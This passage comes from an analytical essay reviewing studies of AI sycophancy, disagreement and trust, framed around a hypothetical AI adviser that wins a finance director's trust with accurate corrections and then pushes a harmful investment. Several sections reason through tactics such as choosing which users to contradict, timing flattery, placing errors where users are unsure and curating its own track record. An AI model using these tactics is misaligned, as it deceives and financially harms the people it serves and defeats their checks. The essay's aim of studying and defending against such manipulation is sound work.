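| Competitor referral | A cheaper source for a side product | A sale of the main product | Concession |
| Vincent | A warning and a cheaper dish | Sales of wine and dessert | Contradiction |

### When customers suspect a motive

All these methods depend on the customer not asking why the seller is being so helpful. Campbell and Kirmani (2000), in *Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge*, found that whether customers ask depends on how easily an ulterior motive comes to mind and how much else they have to think about. Busy customers and onlookers with time to think both took an obvious motive into account. When the motive was less obvious, busy customers were less likely than onlookers to consider it and judged the salesperson more sincere.

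A finance director closing the year's accounts is a busy customer, and her adviser's motive is hard to see. A colleague with more time to read the same messages might become suspicious sooner, but might not be much help if she saw only eight months of accurate corrections.

Criticizing a product can make buyers less suspicious of the seller. In *The effect of the discounted attribute importance in two-sided messages*, Pizzutti, Basso and Gonçalves had 472 people imagine trying on jeans while a salesperson commented on them. Participants trusted the salesperson more, and suspected a sales motive less, when the comment included a drawback. They were less likely to buy if told that the jeans were uncomfortable, but not if told that the jeans needed ironing. Mentioning an unimportant flaw, such as the need for ironing, also made participants more willing to return to the shop and recommend it.

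That willingness to return is a small sign that the trust a seller gains through candour can last beyond the conversation. But people were reporting what they would do in an imaginary shop, and they might return to a shop without believing its next false claim.

Teaching people about sales tactics will not necessarily protect them. *Beyond Skepticism* found in four studies that thinking about persuasion can lead people to find a seller either more or less credible.

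## How users react when an AI system disagrees with them

Customers trusted Vincent, a waiter, when he told them they had ordered badly. In recent experiments, AI systems told people they were wrong about a quarrel, a policy or a piece of code. People usually trusted these systems less than ones that agreed with them, and at best about as much. An AI adviser therefore can't count on winning trust just by disagreeing. But systems that people trusted less sometimes influenced them anyway, so trust ratings alone don't measure how much influence an adviser gains by disagreeing.

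### How agreeable AI systems are

An objection should be most persuasive when it comes from an adviser who nearly always agrees, as many AI systems do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared how 11 language models and people answered questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than people did.

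The researchers also collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. On a separate set of statements about harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models' endorsement rate was 47%, excluding answers that took no clear side.

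Cheng and colleagues tested models available in 2025, but a newer one behaves similarly. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini which of two possible answers the user favoured, then asked it to choose one. Without any special instructions, it chose the user's answer between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions. A model that ignored the user's opinion would have averaged about 50%.

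### Disagreement about people's own behaviour

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In one, 804 people imagined they had written one of the Reddit posts, then read an AI's reply to it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own past with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had told one version of the model to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The table shows how much higher or lower people's average ratings were after agreement than after disagreement.

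| Measure | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −10% |
| Trust in the model's ability | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the model's integrity | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the model again | +13% | +13% |

The two trust measures are close to the two parts of credibility. One covers whether the model is capable, dependable, consistent and meticulous. The other includes whether it is truthful and genuine. In the earlier calculations, a disagreement the user did not check lowered her belief that her adviser was competent but raised her belief that it was candid. Here, the disagreeing model scored lower on both measures.

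This doesn't quite refute the calculations. Participants also used the integrity scale to rate whether the model was considerate and had goodwill, and someone who has just called your behaviour immoral may seem sincere but not considerate. The disagreeing model also opposed every participant, whereas the finance director's adviser objected only when she had made a mistake. The experiments had no neutral model, because people often took neutral replies as approval. It is therefore unclear how much of the gap came from disagreement lowering trust and how much from agreement raising it.

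The last row of the table matters to an adviser that needs time. The earlier estimate of how many corrections are worth making assumed that corrections don't drive the user away. If they do, fewer are worth making, unless the user's employer chose the adviser and she can't easily switch.

### Why disagreement can look biased

Rathje and colleagues (2025) found that people who discussed politics with chatbots rated agreeable ones as less biased than disagreeing ones, although one might expect a disagreeing adviser to seem more impartial. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that participants in that research also became more extreme and more certain after short conversations with sycophantic chatbots, and rated those chatbots' answers more highly.

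This makes sense if users can imagine a kind of adviser that the earlier calculations left out, a partisan of the other side. Suppose a user is 95% sure of a political opinion. She thinks her adviser is equally likely to be impartial, in which case it is right 90% of the time, a partisan who contradicts her 90% of the time, or a flatterer who contradicts her 5% of the time. An impartial adviser would contradict her (0.95 × 0.1) + (0.05 × 0.9) = 14% of the time. After one disagreement,

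P(impartial | disagreement) = 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.90 + 0.05) ≈ 0.13.

The user now thinks there is a 13% chance that the adviser is impartial, down from 33%, and that it is probably partisan. If the adviser had agreed with her, that chance would have risen to 45%. But if she had never suspected partisanship and had thought the adviser equally likely to be impartial or a flatterer, the same disagreement would have raised the chance from 50% to 74%.

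If an AI adviser disagrees with a finance director about whether invoices were counted twice, she has no reason to suspect political bias, so the disagreement could make the adviser look impartial. Disagreeing with a user about immigration could instead make it look biased. An AI system that disagrees strategically to gain trust would therefore do better to build its reputation on subjects that aren't politically contested.

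In experiments described in a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people often called the agreeing model objective, fair or honest. People who talked to the disagreeing model mentioned objectivity about as often. By that measure, disagreement did not affect how objective the model seemed, although people choose what to mention for many reasons.

Some people see a challenge as a sign of objectivity. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without telling them which was which. Of these participants, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. But they were explaining a choice they had already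 made, so their answers don't show that everyone else would have seen the challenge as objective.

### A more reasonable kind of disagreement

Naveed and Fain tested a less crude way to disagree than calling everything a user did immoral, one closer to the approach of the finance director's adviser. They told an "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits, point out faulty reasoning, keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change it, and remain respectful. They compared it with the model's default version and with two versions told to be mildly or strongly sycophantic.

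Each of 200 people talked with one version of the AI system about three proposals: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the default. After adjustment for other differences between the groups, the gap was 0.52 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.78). The objective version also scored lower than the default for respect, by 0.78 points, and for satisfaction, by 0.64.

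Neither of the more sycophantic versions scored significantly higher than the default on any of these ratings, perhaps because the default already agreed with users so often. A company that wanted to please its users would have little reason to make such a model more sycophantic, but it might lose some approval by making it franker.

In a separate study, 198 people drafted two emails, asked one of the four versions for feedback and then revised the emails. The table shows results from both studies and from a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to change its answers to factual questions.

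| Version | Correct answers after pressure | Discussions that changed an opinion rating | Discussions that lowered confidence | Words added to each email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% | 14.7 |
| Default | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% | 8.9 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% | 6.7 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% | 8.8 |

The objective version was much better at defending correct answers, but people rated it lower. This does not necessarily mean they preferred wrong answers, because the factual test was separate from the conversations. Someone discussing a four-day week could not see how well the chatbot defended correct answers to factual questions.

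Naveed and Fain couldn't tell whether people disliked being contradicted or disliked how the model did it. The objective version was instructed to be respectful, but people rated it only 3.66 out of 5 for respect. An AI that disagrees strategically might lose less trust if it did so more politely.

### Praise that gives the game away

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, had 224 people discuss driverless cars with GPT-4o, and varied the chatbot's manners and opinions separately. Some versions adopted the participant's opinion and argued for it, while others kept giving both sides. They told half the versions to offer warm praise and the other half to be neutral and professional. Participants then rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, with items about whether it seemed insincere or was pretending in order to please them.

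| Tone | Takes up the user's opinion | Keeps giving both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

When the chatbot praised people, it seemed more authentic if it didn't adopt their opinion, but when it was neutral, it seemed more authentic if it did. One man with a neutral chatbot thought it agreed with him because he was making good points. Another, whose chatbot agreed with him and praised him, compared it to a yes-man.

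The pattern fits an older finding that constant agreement reveals an ingratiator's ulterior motive. It suggests that an adviser needs to disagree mainly when its praise has already made people suspicious. For example, an accounting program with a dry tone could agree with the finance director and still seem sincere.

The evidence for this is fairly thin. Judging by the standard errors, neither gap in the table would be statistically significant alone, and only the reversal between them was (p = 0.033). People barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary versions 4.97 for friendliness and praise and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang found only an indirect effect on trust, through trust's association with authenticity. The chatbot that gave both sides did not contradict anyone outright, although people found it more irritating than one that took their side.

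In Cheng and colleagues' first experiment, as in Sun and Wang's study, agreement did less for a chatbot's apparent sincerity when the chatbot was also warm. Cheng and colleagues wrote each reply in both a machine-like style and the style of a close friend. In the machine-like style, replies that agreed with the user scored about 0.61 points higher on moral trust than replies that disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 7. The reported interaction between style and agreement, which was only just significant, implies that this difference shrank to about 0.04 points in the friendly style.

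An adviser could therefore lose little by kindly telling a user that she is wrong. However, friendliness made no clear difference to how competent people thought the disagreeing model was or to how willing they were to use it again.

Other users lose trust once they notice flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed what people wrote about ChatGPT's sycophancy and found complaints about trust in about 1.29% of discussions. One user was annoyed that he couldn't trust ChatGPT's evaluation. We can't infer from that percentage how common the reaction is, since people who lose trust in a chatbot may stop using it without writing about it.

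### Questions with a right answer

Most of these studies concerned personal behaviour or politics, where a user can't look up whether the AI is right. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) instead used factual questions. One group used a version of ChatGPT designed to be sycophantic, and another used the standard version. Participants had to use the model at first and could then choose whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less. They could check its answers, so they may have been reacting to its errors rather than its flattery.

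In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to find faults in two programs. Each student worked with two chatbots. When a student proposed a mistaken explanation, one chatbot endorsed it, while the other pointed out the misconception, often after some friendly words. The researchers gave the system the solutions so it could recognise the students' mistakes. The students could see how well their programs performed after each change.

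This is the experiment most like the finance director's first eight months. The corrections were about matters of fact and were generally right, and the students could see results. If polite, accurate corrections were enough to win people's trust, the chatbot that corrected students should have had a clear advantage.

In a study of 24 students, participants rated a chatbot that agreed with them and one that corrected them as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, and 71% noticed no difference between the two. Yet unhelpful over-reliance made up 47.4% of interactions with the agreeing chatbot and only 3% with the correcting one, and students did significantly better with the correcting one. A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference in ratings. But most students' failure to notice any difference suggests that users may give an adviser little credit for a correction unless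 they realise afterwards that it saved them from a mistake.

Agreement may also be less attractive when people want information. Ibrahim and colleagues asked 391 people to discuss a personal situation with either a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot. People thought the sycophantic one gave them much more validation (by 0.73 standard deviations) and more emotional support (0.54), but they saw no significant difference in practical advice and new perspectives (0.07). The finance director wants her accounts to be right, so her adviser probably has less to lose by contradicting her than a companion chatbot has by contradicting its user.

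A chatbot can make people more confident in a wrong guess. In Batista and Griffiths's experiment, 557 people tried to guess the rule behind the numbers 2, 4 and 6, then received new examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all the numbers were even. Only 5.9% of those using an ordinary chatbot found it, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. Someone who guesses "numbers that increase by two" and then sees 8, 10 and 12 will feel surer of that guess, although those numbers fit the real rule just as well. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one that the researchers had told to confirm their guesses.

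When an adviser's agreement makes a user more confident, later disagreement lowers her trust in the adviser more. In the earlier example, contradicting a user who was 80% sure of her answer lowered her belief that the adviser was competent from 50% to 37%. If months of agreement had made her 95% sure, the same contradiction would lower it to 25%. An adviser that plans to correct her should therefore avoid encouraging her on the same subject beforehand.

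### Three weeks of being challenged

People might dislike a blunt adviser at first and come to value it later. Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people, including a group that used no chatbot. The others discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions over three weeks. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so a good adviser would often have had reason to object.

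Throughout the study, people felt that the sycophantic chatbot understood them better than the other two did, found it more helpful, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Feeling understood was the only session rating that increased over time, and it increased fastest with the sycophantic chatbot.

Three weeks gave the challenging chatbot fairly little time to build a reputation, and the study's design made it harder. The researchers reset the chat history after every session, so the chatbot could not remind people when its advice from the week before, about sleep for example, had been right. People could bring up earlier advice themselves, but many of their decisions would not have had clear results by then.

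### Following an adviser you like less

A low trust rating would hurt a strategic adviser only if it made people less likely to follow its advice. If it did, no later gain would be large enough to make correcting users worthwhile. But people's ratings of an adviser don't reliably predict what it can get them to do.

The clearest evidence on whether trust affects influence comes from Cheng and colleagues' third experiment, in which 801 people read replies written by an AI. The researchers told some of them that a person had written the reply. These people trusted its ability 0.56 points more and its integrity 1.09 points more than people who knew it came from an AI. This difference in trust was larger than the one between replies that agreed and replies that disagreed, but the label did not significantly affect how far the reply changed people's view of their own behaviour or their willingness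 to make amends.

The disagreeing model could also influence people, even though they trusted it less. After reading or hearing its criticism, 75% of people apologised or admitted fault when they wrote to the other person in the conflict, compared with 50% of those whose AI had taken their side. The study had no neutral group, so some of that gap may be due to the agreeing model discouraging apologies.

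Naveed and Fain's participants also changed their opinion ratings about as often with the objective version as with the others. The objective version seems to have had more effect on how convinced they were, which *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) distinguishes from switching sides. Participants lost confidence in 13.9% of discussions with the objective version, compared with 3.6% for the default. However, they also lost confidence in 9.7% of discussions with the strongly sycophantic version, and the overall difference among the four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.056).

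The emails showed a similar pattern. People who got feedback from the objective version added about eight more words per email than people who got it from the mildly sycophantic one. They were apparently willing to do the extra work, although it didn't make their emails detectably better.

These results show influence only on the subject under discussion. None of the experiments had the adviser contradict people on one subject and then give them a harmful recommendation on another. The experiments also measured trust soon after the conversation, when any irritation was fresh. The finance director might resent a correction at first but be grateful for it after the audit.

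A project at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy may help explain some of the disagreement between the studies. LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an ongoing experiment that separately varies how far an AI bends its answer towards the user's belief and how much it flatters the user. The researchers plan to measure how much weight people give the AI's answer in their final judgments, and how good those judgments are.

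### Choosing whom to contradict

Experimenters assign people to a disagreeing chatbot at random, so they measure the average effect of disagreement. A strategic adviser can choose whom to disagree with. In Ibrahim and colleagues' test of 500 people, the reported statistics imply that the two less popular chatbots received 25% and 20% of the choices. The challenging chatbot was one of these two, so between a fifth and a quarter of people preferred it even after trying a flattering one.

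An AI adviser could look for users who trust it more when it disagrees with them. It might make one small, easily checked correction, then correct the user again if she thanks it or go back to agreeing if she argues. Disagreement might then be correlated with higher trust across all its users, even if the same disagreement would lower trust among users chosen at random.

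## Whether being proved right makes later false advice more persuasive

An AI adviser that chooses its users well might contradict them without losing their trust, but strategic disagreement works only if that trust also makes them accept something false later. Jones and colleagues came closest to testing this, in four experiments where people discussed a series of questions with an adviser that sometimes argued for the wrong answer. People who had seen an AI adviser proved right were much more likely to believe it when it was wrong. But the experiments did not vary how often the adviser disagreed, so they can't show whether contradicting people adds to the effect of being right.

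### A perfect record, then a false answer

In the first experiment, 123 students each answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. For each question, they chose between two answers and said how sure they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be if shrunk to the same size. Only 49% of the students' answers were right.

Each student then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The student had felt sure about the first four questions, but had got two of them wrong. The adviser agreed with the student on two of these four and disagreed on the other two. It was right on all four for some students, on two for others, and on none for the rest. After each conversation, the student answered again and then learned the correct answer.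 On the fifth question, where the student had been close to guessing, the adviser always disagreed and was right about half the time.

The adviser with the perfect record confirmed two of the student's correct answers and contradicted two wrong ones, and the researchers then revealed that it had been right. It therefore behaved much like the finance director's adviser.

On the fifth question, students adopted the adviser's answer 95% of the time after a perfect record, 80% after a mixed one and 61% when the adviser had always been wrong. They were so unsure of their original answers that about 40% might have switched by chance.

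When the adviser's fifth answer was false, it persuaded 23 of 24 students (96%) after a perfect record and 15 of 21 (71%) after a mixed one. These groups were small, and if the record had made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise about 4% of the time. The conversations lasted only 1.2 minutes on average.

### When nobody reveals the answers

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 new students, but the researchers did not tell them the correct answers. This time, the adviser's record made no difference. It succeeded on the fifth question 90% of the time when it had always been right, 88% when it had been right half the time and 89% when it had always been wrong.

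These students had little confidence in their answers to the fifth question, so almost any adviser might have persuaded them. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The researchers chose a last question that the student had answered correctly and felt very sure about (95% on average), and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. They randomly chose which students would learn the correct answers along the way. Some students saw only a one-line hint stating the adviser's answer, with no conversation. The table shows how many students gave up their correct answer.

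| Adviser and record | Learned the correct answers | Did not learn them |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, always right before | 67% | 38% |
| Conversation, always wrong before | 21% | 48% |
| One-line hint, always right before | 25% | 19% |
| One-line hint, always wrong before | 6% | 16% |

The top row is the most relevant to strategic disagreement. The adviser had been right four times in both groups, but it persuaded far more students to believe something false when they knew it had been right. With about 50 students in each group, a gap that large would rarely occur by chance.

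Students who learned the answers also discovered that they had been confidently wrong about two questions, and some may have followed the adviser because they trusted themselves less. Self-doubt can't be the whole explanation, because students with the always-wrong adviser made the same discovery and became less likely to follow its advice. But corrections may also give an adviser influence by making people doubt themselves. After eight months of learning about her mistakes, the finance director might doubt her own judgment about the reserve.

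A good record also made the one-line hints more persuasive, although they contained no reasons or personality. Jones and colleagues think students may simply have learned that the adviser's answers were reliable. If so, the adviser gained influence by seeming competent, and students didn't need to judge its honesty. Strategic disagreement is supposed to work partly by making the adviser look honest, but this experiment gives little support to that claim.

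Students who did not learn the answers could still spot some bad advice. On the early questions where the adviser disagreed with them, they accepted 81% of its true answers and only 48% of its false ones. Yet the false answers did not make them trust it less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students felt sure enough to keep their own answers but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

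### Why human advisers gained less

The fourth experiment compared AI advisers with human ones, using 386 people recruited online. Some discussed the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5 and others with another participant, who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who received advice learned the correct answers. The adviser had been right on either all four opening questions or two of them.

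On the last question, GPT-5 succeeded 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The human advisers succeeded 51% and 45% of the time, respectively, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

People may have given human advisers less credit because the advisers explained their answers poorly. Even when the researchers assigned them the correct answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One human adviser wrote that the helium in a balloon "makes it defy gravity". GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. An AI adviser that shows the finance director where she counted an invoice twice might therefore gain more from being right than a colleague who says only that her total looks too high.

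The first time GPT-5 disagreed with people, before it had any track record, it persuaded them 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisers. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is usually lost rather than gained. After a perfect record, GPT-5's success rate was 90%, but the rise was not statistically significant. However, GPT-5 had argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. One way of accounting for this difference put the rise at 74% to 90% (p = 0.041), but another left it uncertain (p = 0.098).

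If people readily believe an AI adviser they have just started using, strategic disagreement may be more useful for keeping trust than for building it. An adviser trying to convince users of something trivial would have no reason to wait eight months. But these participants had nothing at stake, since the researchers did not pay them for correct answers. The finance director would presumably not have handed over her company's reserve on the first day.

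### Mistakes and lies look alike

After the first experiment, students rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were errors, and how likely that somebody had instructed it to mislead them. Those with the always-wrong adviser rated error 5.7 and deliberate deception 5.9. After a perfect record, the ratings were 4.3 and 4.2. The two ratings were close in both cases, so students could not tell why the adviser had been wrong, although they knew roughly how often it had been.

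This would help an adviser keep some trust after someone discovers that its advice was false. If the investment fails, the finance director may decide that the adviser is good at bookkeeping but bad at investment, and stop asking it about investments while still trusting it with the invoices, where it could still do harm. In Benabou and Laroque's model, an opportunist can keep manipulating investors for the same reason.

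Jones and colleagues also found that when a language model opened a conversation with flattery, its odds of talking the person out of their answer were about 2.5 times as high. That difference would raise a 70% success rate to about 85%. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may have been more common with people who were already easier to persuade. Still, the result suggests that an adviser could praise a user while contradicting her.

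### Accurate advisers who disagree more

In all four experiments, the adviser disagreed on two of the first four questions and on the last one, whatever its record of accuracy. The results therefore show the value of being right, but not of disagreeing. To separate the two, researchers need to compare advisers that are equally accurate but disagree at different rates.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, showed people two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and asked which held more. A computer adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 70% of the time. After people answered, one of four fictional advisers, each with a photograph and a recorded voice, gave an opinion, and people could change their answer.

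In one experiment with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung set how often each adviser agreed with participants when they were right and when they were wrong. A typical participant would get seven out of ten answers right, so the table shows averages for ten answers.

| Adviser | Accuracy | Agreement | Mistakes caught, out of 3 | Right answers challenged, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and agreeable | 80% | 80% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
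| Accurate and disagreeing | 80% | 60% | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Inaccurate and agreeable | 60% | 80% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Inaccurate and disagreeing | 60% | 60% | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Half the people heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong. They trusted accurate advisers more than inaccurate ones, but they also trusted advisers who tended to agree with them more than equally accurate advisers who tended to disagree. People who heard no tone also said they trusted the agreeing advisers more, but accuracy made no difference to their ratings. Accuracy did affect how far they changed their answers, though less than agreement did.

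Of the two accurate advisers, people placed less trust in the one that disagreed more often, even when they could learn who was right. This is evidence against strategic disagreement. However, although the less trusted adviser caught five mistakes for every three the agreeable one caught, it also challenged three times as many correct answers. The finance director's adviser, by contrast, never raised a false alarm, and people might well prefer a frequent critic that is always right.

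In another of their experiments, which analysed 48 people, the advisers were equally accurate and agreed equally often, but differed in when they agreed. When people had answered correctly, one adviser agreed more often if they were confident, and another agreed more often if they were unsure. People who heard no tone trusted the adviser who backed their confident answers most, though not clearly more than the one who backed their unsure answers. Those who heard the tone trusted the adviser who backed their unsure answers significantly more than the one who backed their confident answers. Pescetelli and Yeung had not predicted this preference, but it makes sense, because support is more useful to someone in doubt. An adviser could therefore gain trust by choosing when to agree as well as when to disagree.

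### Agreement as a stand-in for accuracy

When nobody reveals the answers, a user who judges an adviser by how often it agrees with her is not being foolish. Suppose she is right with probability a, her adviser is right with probability b, and they make their mistakes independently. On questions with two possible answers, they agree with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

If a person is right 70% of the time, an adviser who is right 80% of the time agrees with her on 62% of questions, and one who is right 60% of the time agrees on 54%. In Pescetelli and Yeung's first experiment, where the advisers' mistakes were independent of people's own, more accurate advisers had more influence even on people who heard no feedback tone.

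But the method fails with flatterers. An adviser who is never wrong agrees with this user on only 70% of questions, while one who repeats whatever she says agrees on all of them. A user who can't check the answers and judges only by agreement will rank the flatterer above the perfect adviser.

Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people judge computer models this way too. They asked 301 people to predict whether participants in speed-dating events wanted to see their dates again. After each prediction, a model gave its own, and people could revise theirs. The researchers chose the first 20 cases because most people felt sure about them. In these cases, the model agreed with the majority view 40%, 70% or 100% of the time, depending on the group. Its accuracy was 70% in every group, but nobody learned this.

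All the groups then saw the same ten predictions from the model on harder cases. People whose model had agreed with them more often were more likely to follow these predictions, including the wrong ones. They also thought the model was more accurate, competent and reliable. When accuracy was equal, earlier disagreement made the model less able to mislead people.

In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin varied how often the model agreed with people and how accurate it was. After the first 20 predictions, they told people the model's overall accuracy so far. People then relied more on the model with 80% accuracy than on the one with 50%, and its earlier agreement with them no longer had a significant effect. This single accuracy figure was enough to stop people from penalising disagreement, but the experiment did not find that people relied more on a model that had disagreed with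 them more.

These models were older and simpler than today's chatbots. They gave predictions without reasons, so they could not soften a disagreement or explain it.

### The mistakes that cost an adviser most

An adviser loses more trust by being wrong about something the user feels sure of. In *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, Lu, Li and colleagues had 225 people identify birds in photographs with the help of an AI that was normally 96% accurate. The researchers tampered with five of the first 16 photographs to make the AI misidentify them. They chose the five at random for some people, and for others chose photographs that most people would find easy.

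People followed the AI less on ten later photographs, where it made no mistakes, if its earlier errors had been on easy photographs. The effect was small (p = 0.031), and the fall in stated trust was less certain (p = 0.07). Among people whose first answer differed from the AI's, there was no clear difference in how often they switched to its answer.

This result implies that an adviser would keep more of its influence if its errors, deliberate or not, were on subjects about which the user has no firm opinion. Jones and colleagues found that people were also easier to persuade of false answers on such subjects. When people were only 50% confident, language models persuaded them of false answers about as often as true ones. At 90% confidence, the models persuaded them of true answers more often, by about 17 percentage points.

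Feeling sure is not very reliable protection, since 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who enjoyed thinking hard were harder to persuade, but those who rated themselves as more expert were not.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, tracked trust over a longer run of bad advice. They showed 205 people 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. Thirty of the answers were wrong and had misleading explanations. People rated their trust at about 4.4 out of 7 for the wrong answers and 4.75 for the right ones. On the hardest questions, they trusted the wrong answers slightly more.

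Average trust fell only from about 4.9 to 4.5 over the 40 questions, even though three-quarters of the answers were wrong. A misleading explanation did not make people trust the next one less. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that when they withheld the correct answers, the adviser's errors did little to reduce its influence.

Fan and colleagues also report that trust fell sharply after several "detected" attacks in a row, to about 2 out of 7 after ten. But they counted any trust rating of 3 or below as a detection. Someone who distrusts everything would be recorded as detecting many attacks in a row, and would then give another low rating, without having detected anything. So the result doesn't show that people learn to catch false explanations with practice.

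### The missing experiment

A direct test would compare equally accurate advisers that disagree with the user at different rates, then have each give one false recommendation. This is hard to arrange because an adviser that is always right disagrees exactly when the user is wrong. Researchers could ask people all the questions beforehand, as Jones and colleagues did. They could then give each person in an agreement group four questions they had answered correctly, and each person in a correction group four they had answered wrongly. An always-correct adviser would agree with everyone in the first group and contradict everyone in the second.

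People in the correction group would also learn how often they were wrong, and might follow the false recommendation out of self-doubt. A blind group could separate self-doubt from trust in the adviser. Its members would also get four questions they had answered wrongly, but would know that the adviser had answered without seeing their answers. They would learn as much about their own mistakes and the adviser's accuracy as the correction group, but would have no evidence that the adviser was willing to tell them they were wrong. If the correction group followed the false recommendation more often than the blind group, the likely reason would be that its members had seen this willingness.

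The available evidence is mixed. In the earlier calculations, a disagreement that proves right raises the chance that an adviser is both candid and competent from 25% to 56%, while an agreement that proves right raises it only to 26%. Pescetelli and Yeung's results, however, suggest that people would prefer the adviser that agreed with them.

The test would need many more participants than these studies had. If 70% of the correction group and 60% of the blind group followed the false recommendation, researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 50 in Jones and colleagues' third experiment.

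It should also be more like the finance director's situation. The corrections might concern arithmetic and the false recommendation an investment, with part of each participant's payment at stake. The recommendation should come weeks after the corrections, because Jones and colleagues held all five conversations in one sitting, and nobody knows how long the trust gained from a correction lasts.

### When outcome feedback protects users

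In the third experiment, outcome feedback reduced the share of students who followed the last false answer of an adviser that was always wrong, from 48% to 21%. But when the adviser had been right until that last answer, feedback increased the share from 38% to 67%.

A strategic adviser would be in the same position as the adviser that had always been right. Feedback on the invoices would lead users to trust it more, much as a real payout leads a victim to trust a con man. Telling users to check their AI's work is good advice when the system is careless, but it could make them more vulnerable to a system that is accurate except when false advice serves its aim.

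Publishing an adviser's overall accuracy has the same weakness. Suppose 95 of every 100 questions are about bookkeeping, where the adviser is right 99% of the time, and the other five are about investment, where it is right half the time, no better than chance. Its overall accuracy is about 97%, which the finance director might take as a reason to trust its investment advice.

Accuracy figures also give every answer equal weight. If the adviser made 160 corrections over eight months, each saving the company $2,000, it saved $320,000. If its one bad recommendation then lost $10 million, it was right more than 99% of the time but lost the company about 31 times as much as it saved. Weighting answers by the money at stake would reveal the problem only after the loss.

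An adviser may also be able to choose what goes into its record. Nobody asked the finance director's adviser to look for double-counted invoices, so it could mention the errors it was certain about and keep quiet about the rest. A user can make this harder by choosing the questions herself and counting unanswered questions as failures. She could also ask for investment recommendations and track them on paper for a year before risking any money. This trial would expose an incompetent adviser, but an opportunist that knew no money was at stake could give good recommendations until it ended.

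Feedback is safest when it comes before the decision and concerns the recommendation itself. The finance director could ask someone independent of the adviser to examine the investment vehicle, without mentioning the adviser's good record with invoices.

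## Trust games with trained programs and language models

In the experiments on false advice, researchers decided beforehand when the adviser would be wrong, whereas a strategic adviser would have to choose the moment itself. Simple programs rewarded only for their own gain have learned to do this in games, earning people's trust and then exploiting it. Language models without special training for such games have behaved less predictably. In several games, they broke promises at the start and became more honest later.

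### A program that learned when to stop paying

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a game with an investor and a trustee. In each of ten rounds, the investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to the trustee. The experimenters triple the amount she sends, and the trustee chooses how much to return. If she sends 10 units, the trustee gets 30, and if it returns half, she ends the round with 25 units and the trustee with 15. She loses money whenever the trustee returns less than a third of what it received.

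People played the investor and a program played the trustee. The program had learned its strategy through reinforcement learning, with the money it kept as its reward. It tried actions many times and came to choose those that earned the most in total, including some that cost it money at first.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their program against a simulated investor because training it on real people would have taken far too many games. They based the simulation on the choices of 232 people, who had generally invested more after getting a larger share back. The trained program then played 209 real people. It repaid them generously at first, later cut its repayments sharply, and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned as much as 75% to encourage them to send more.

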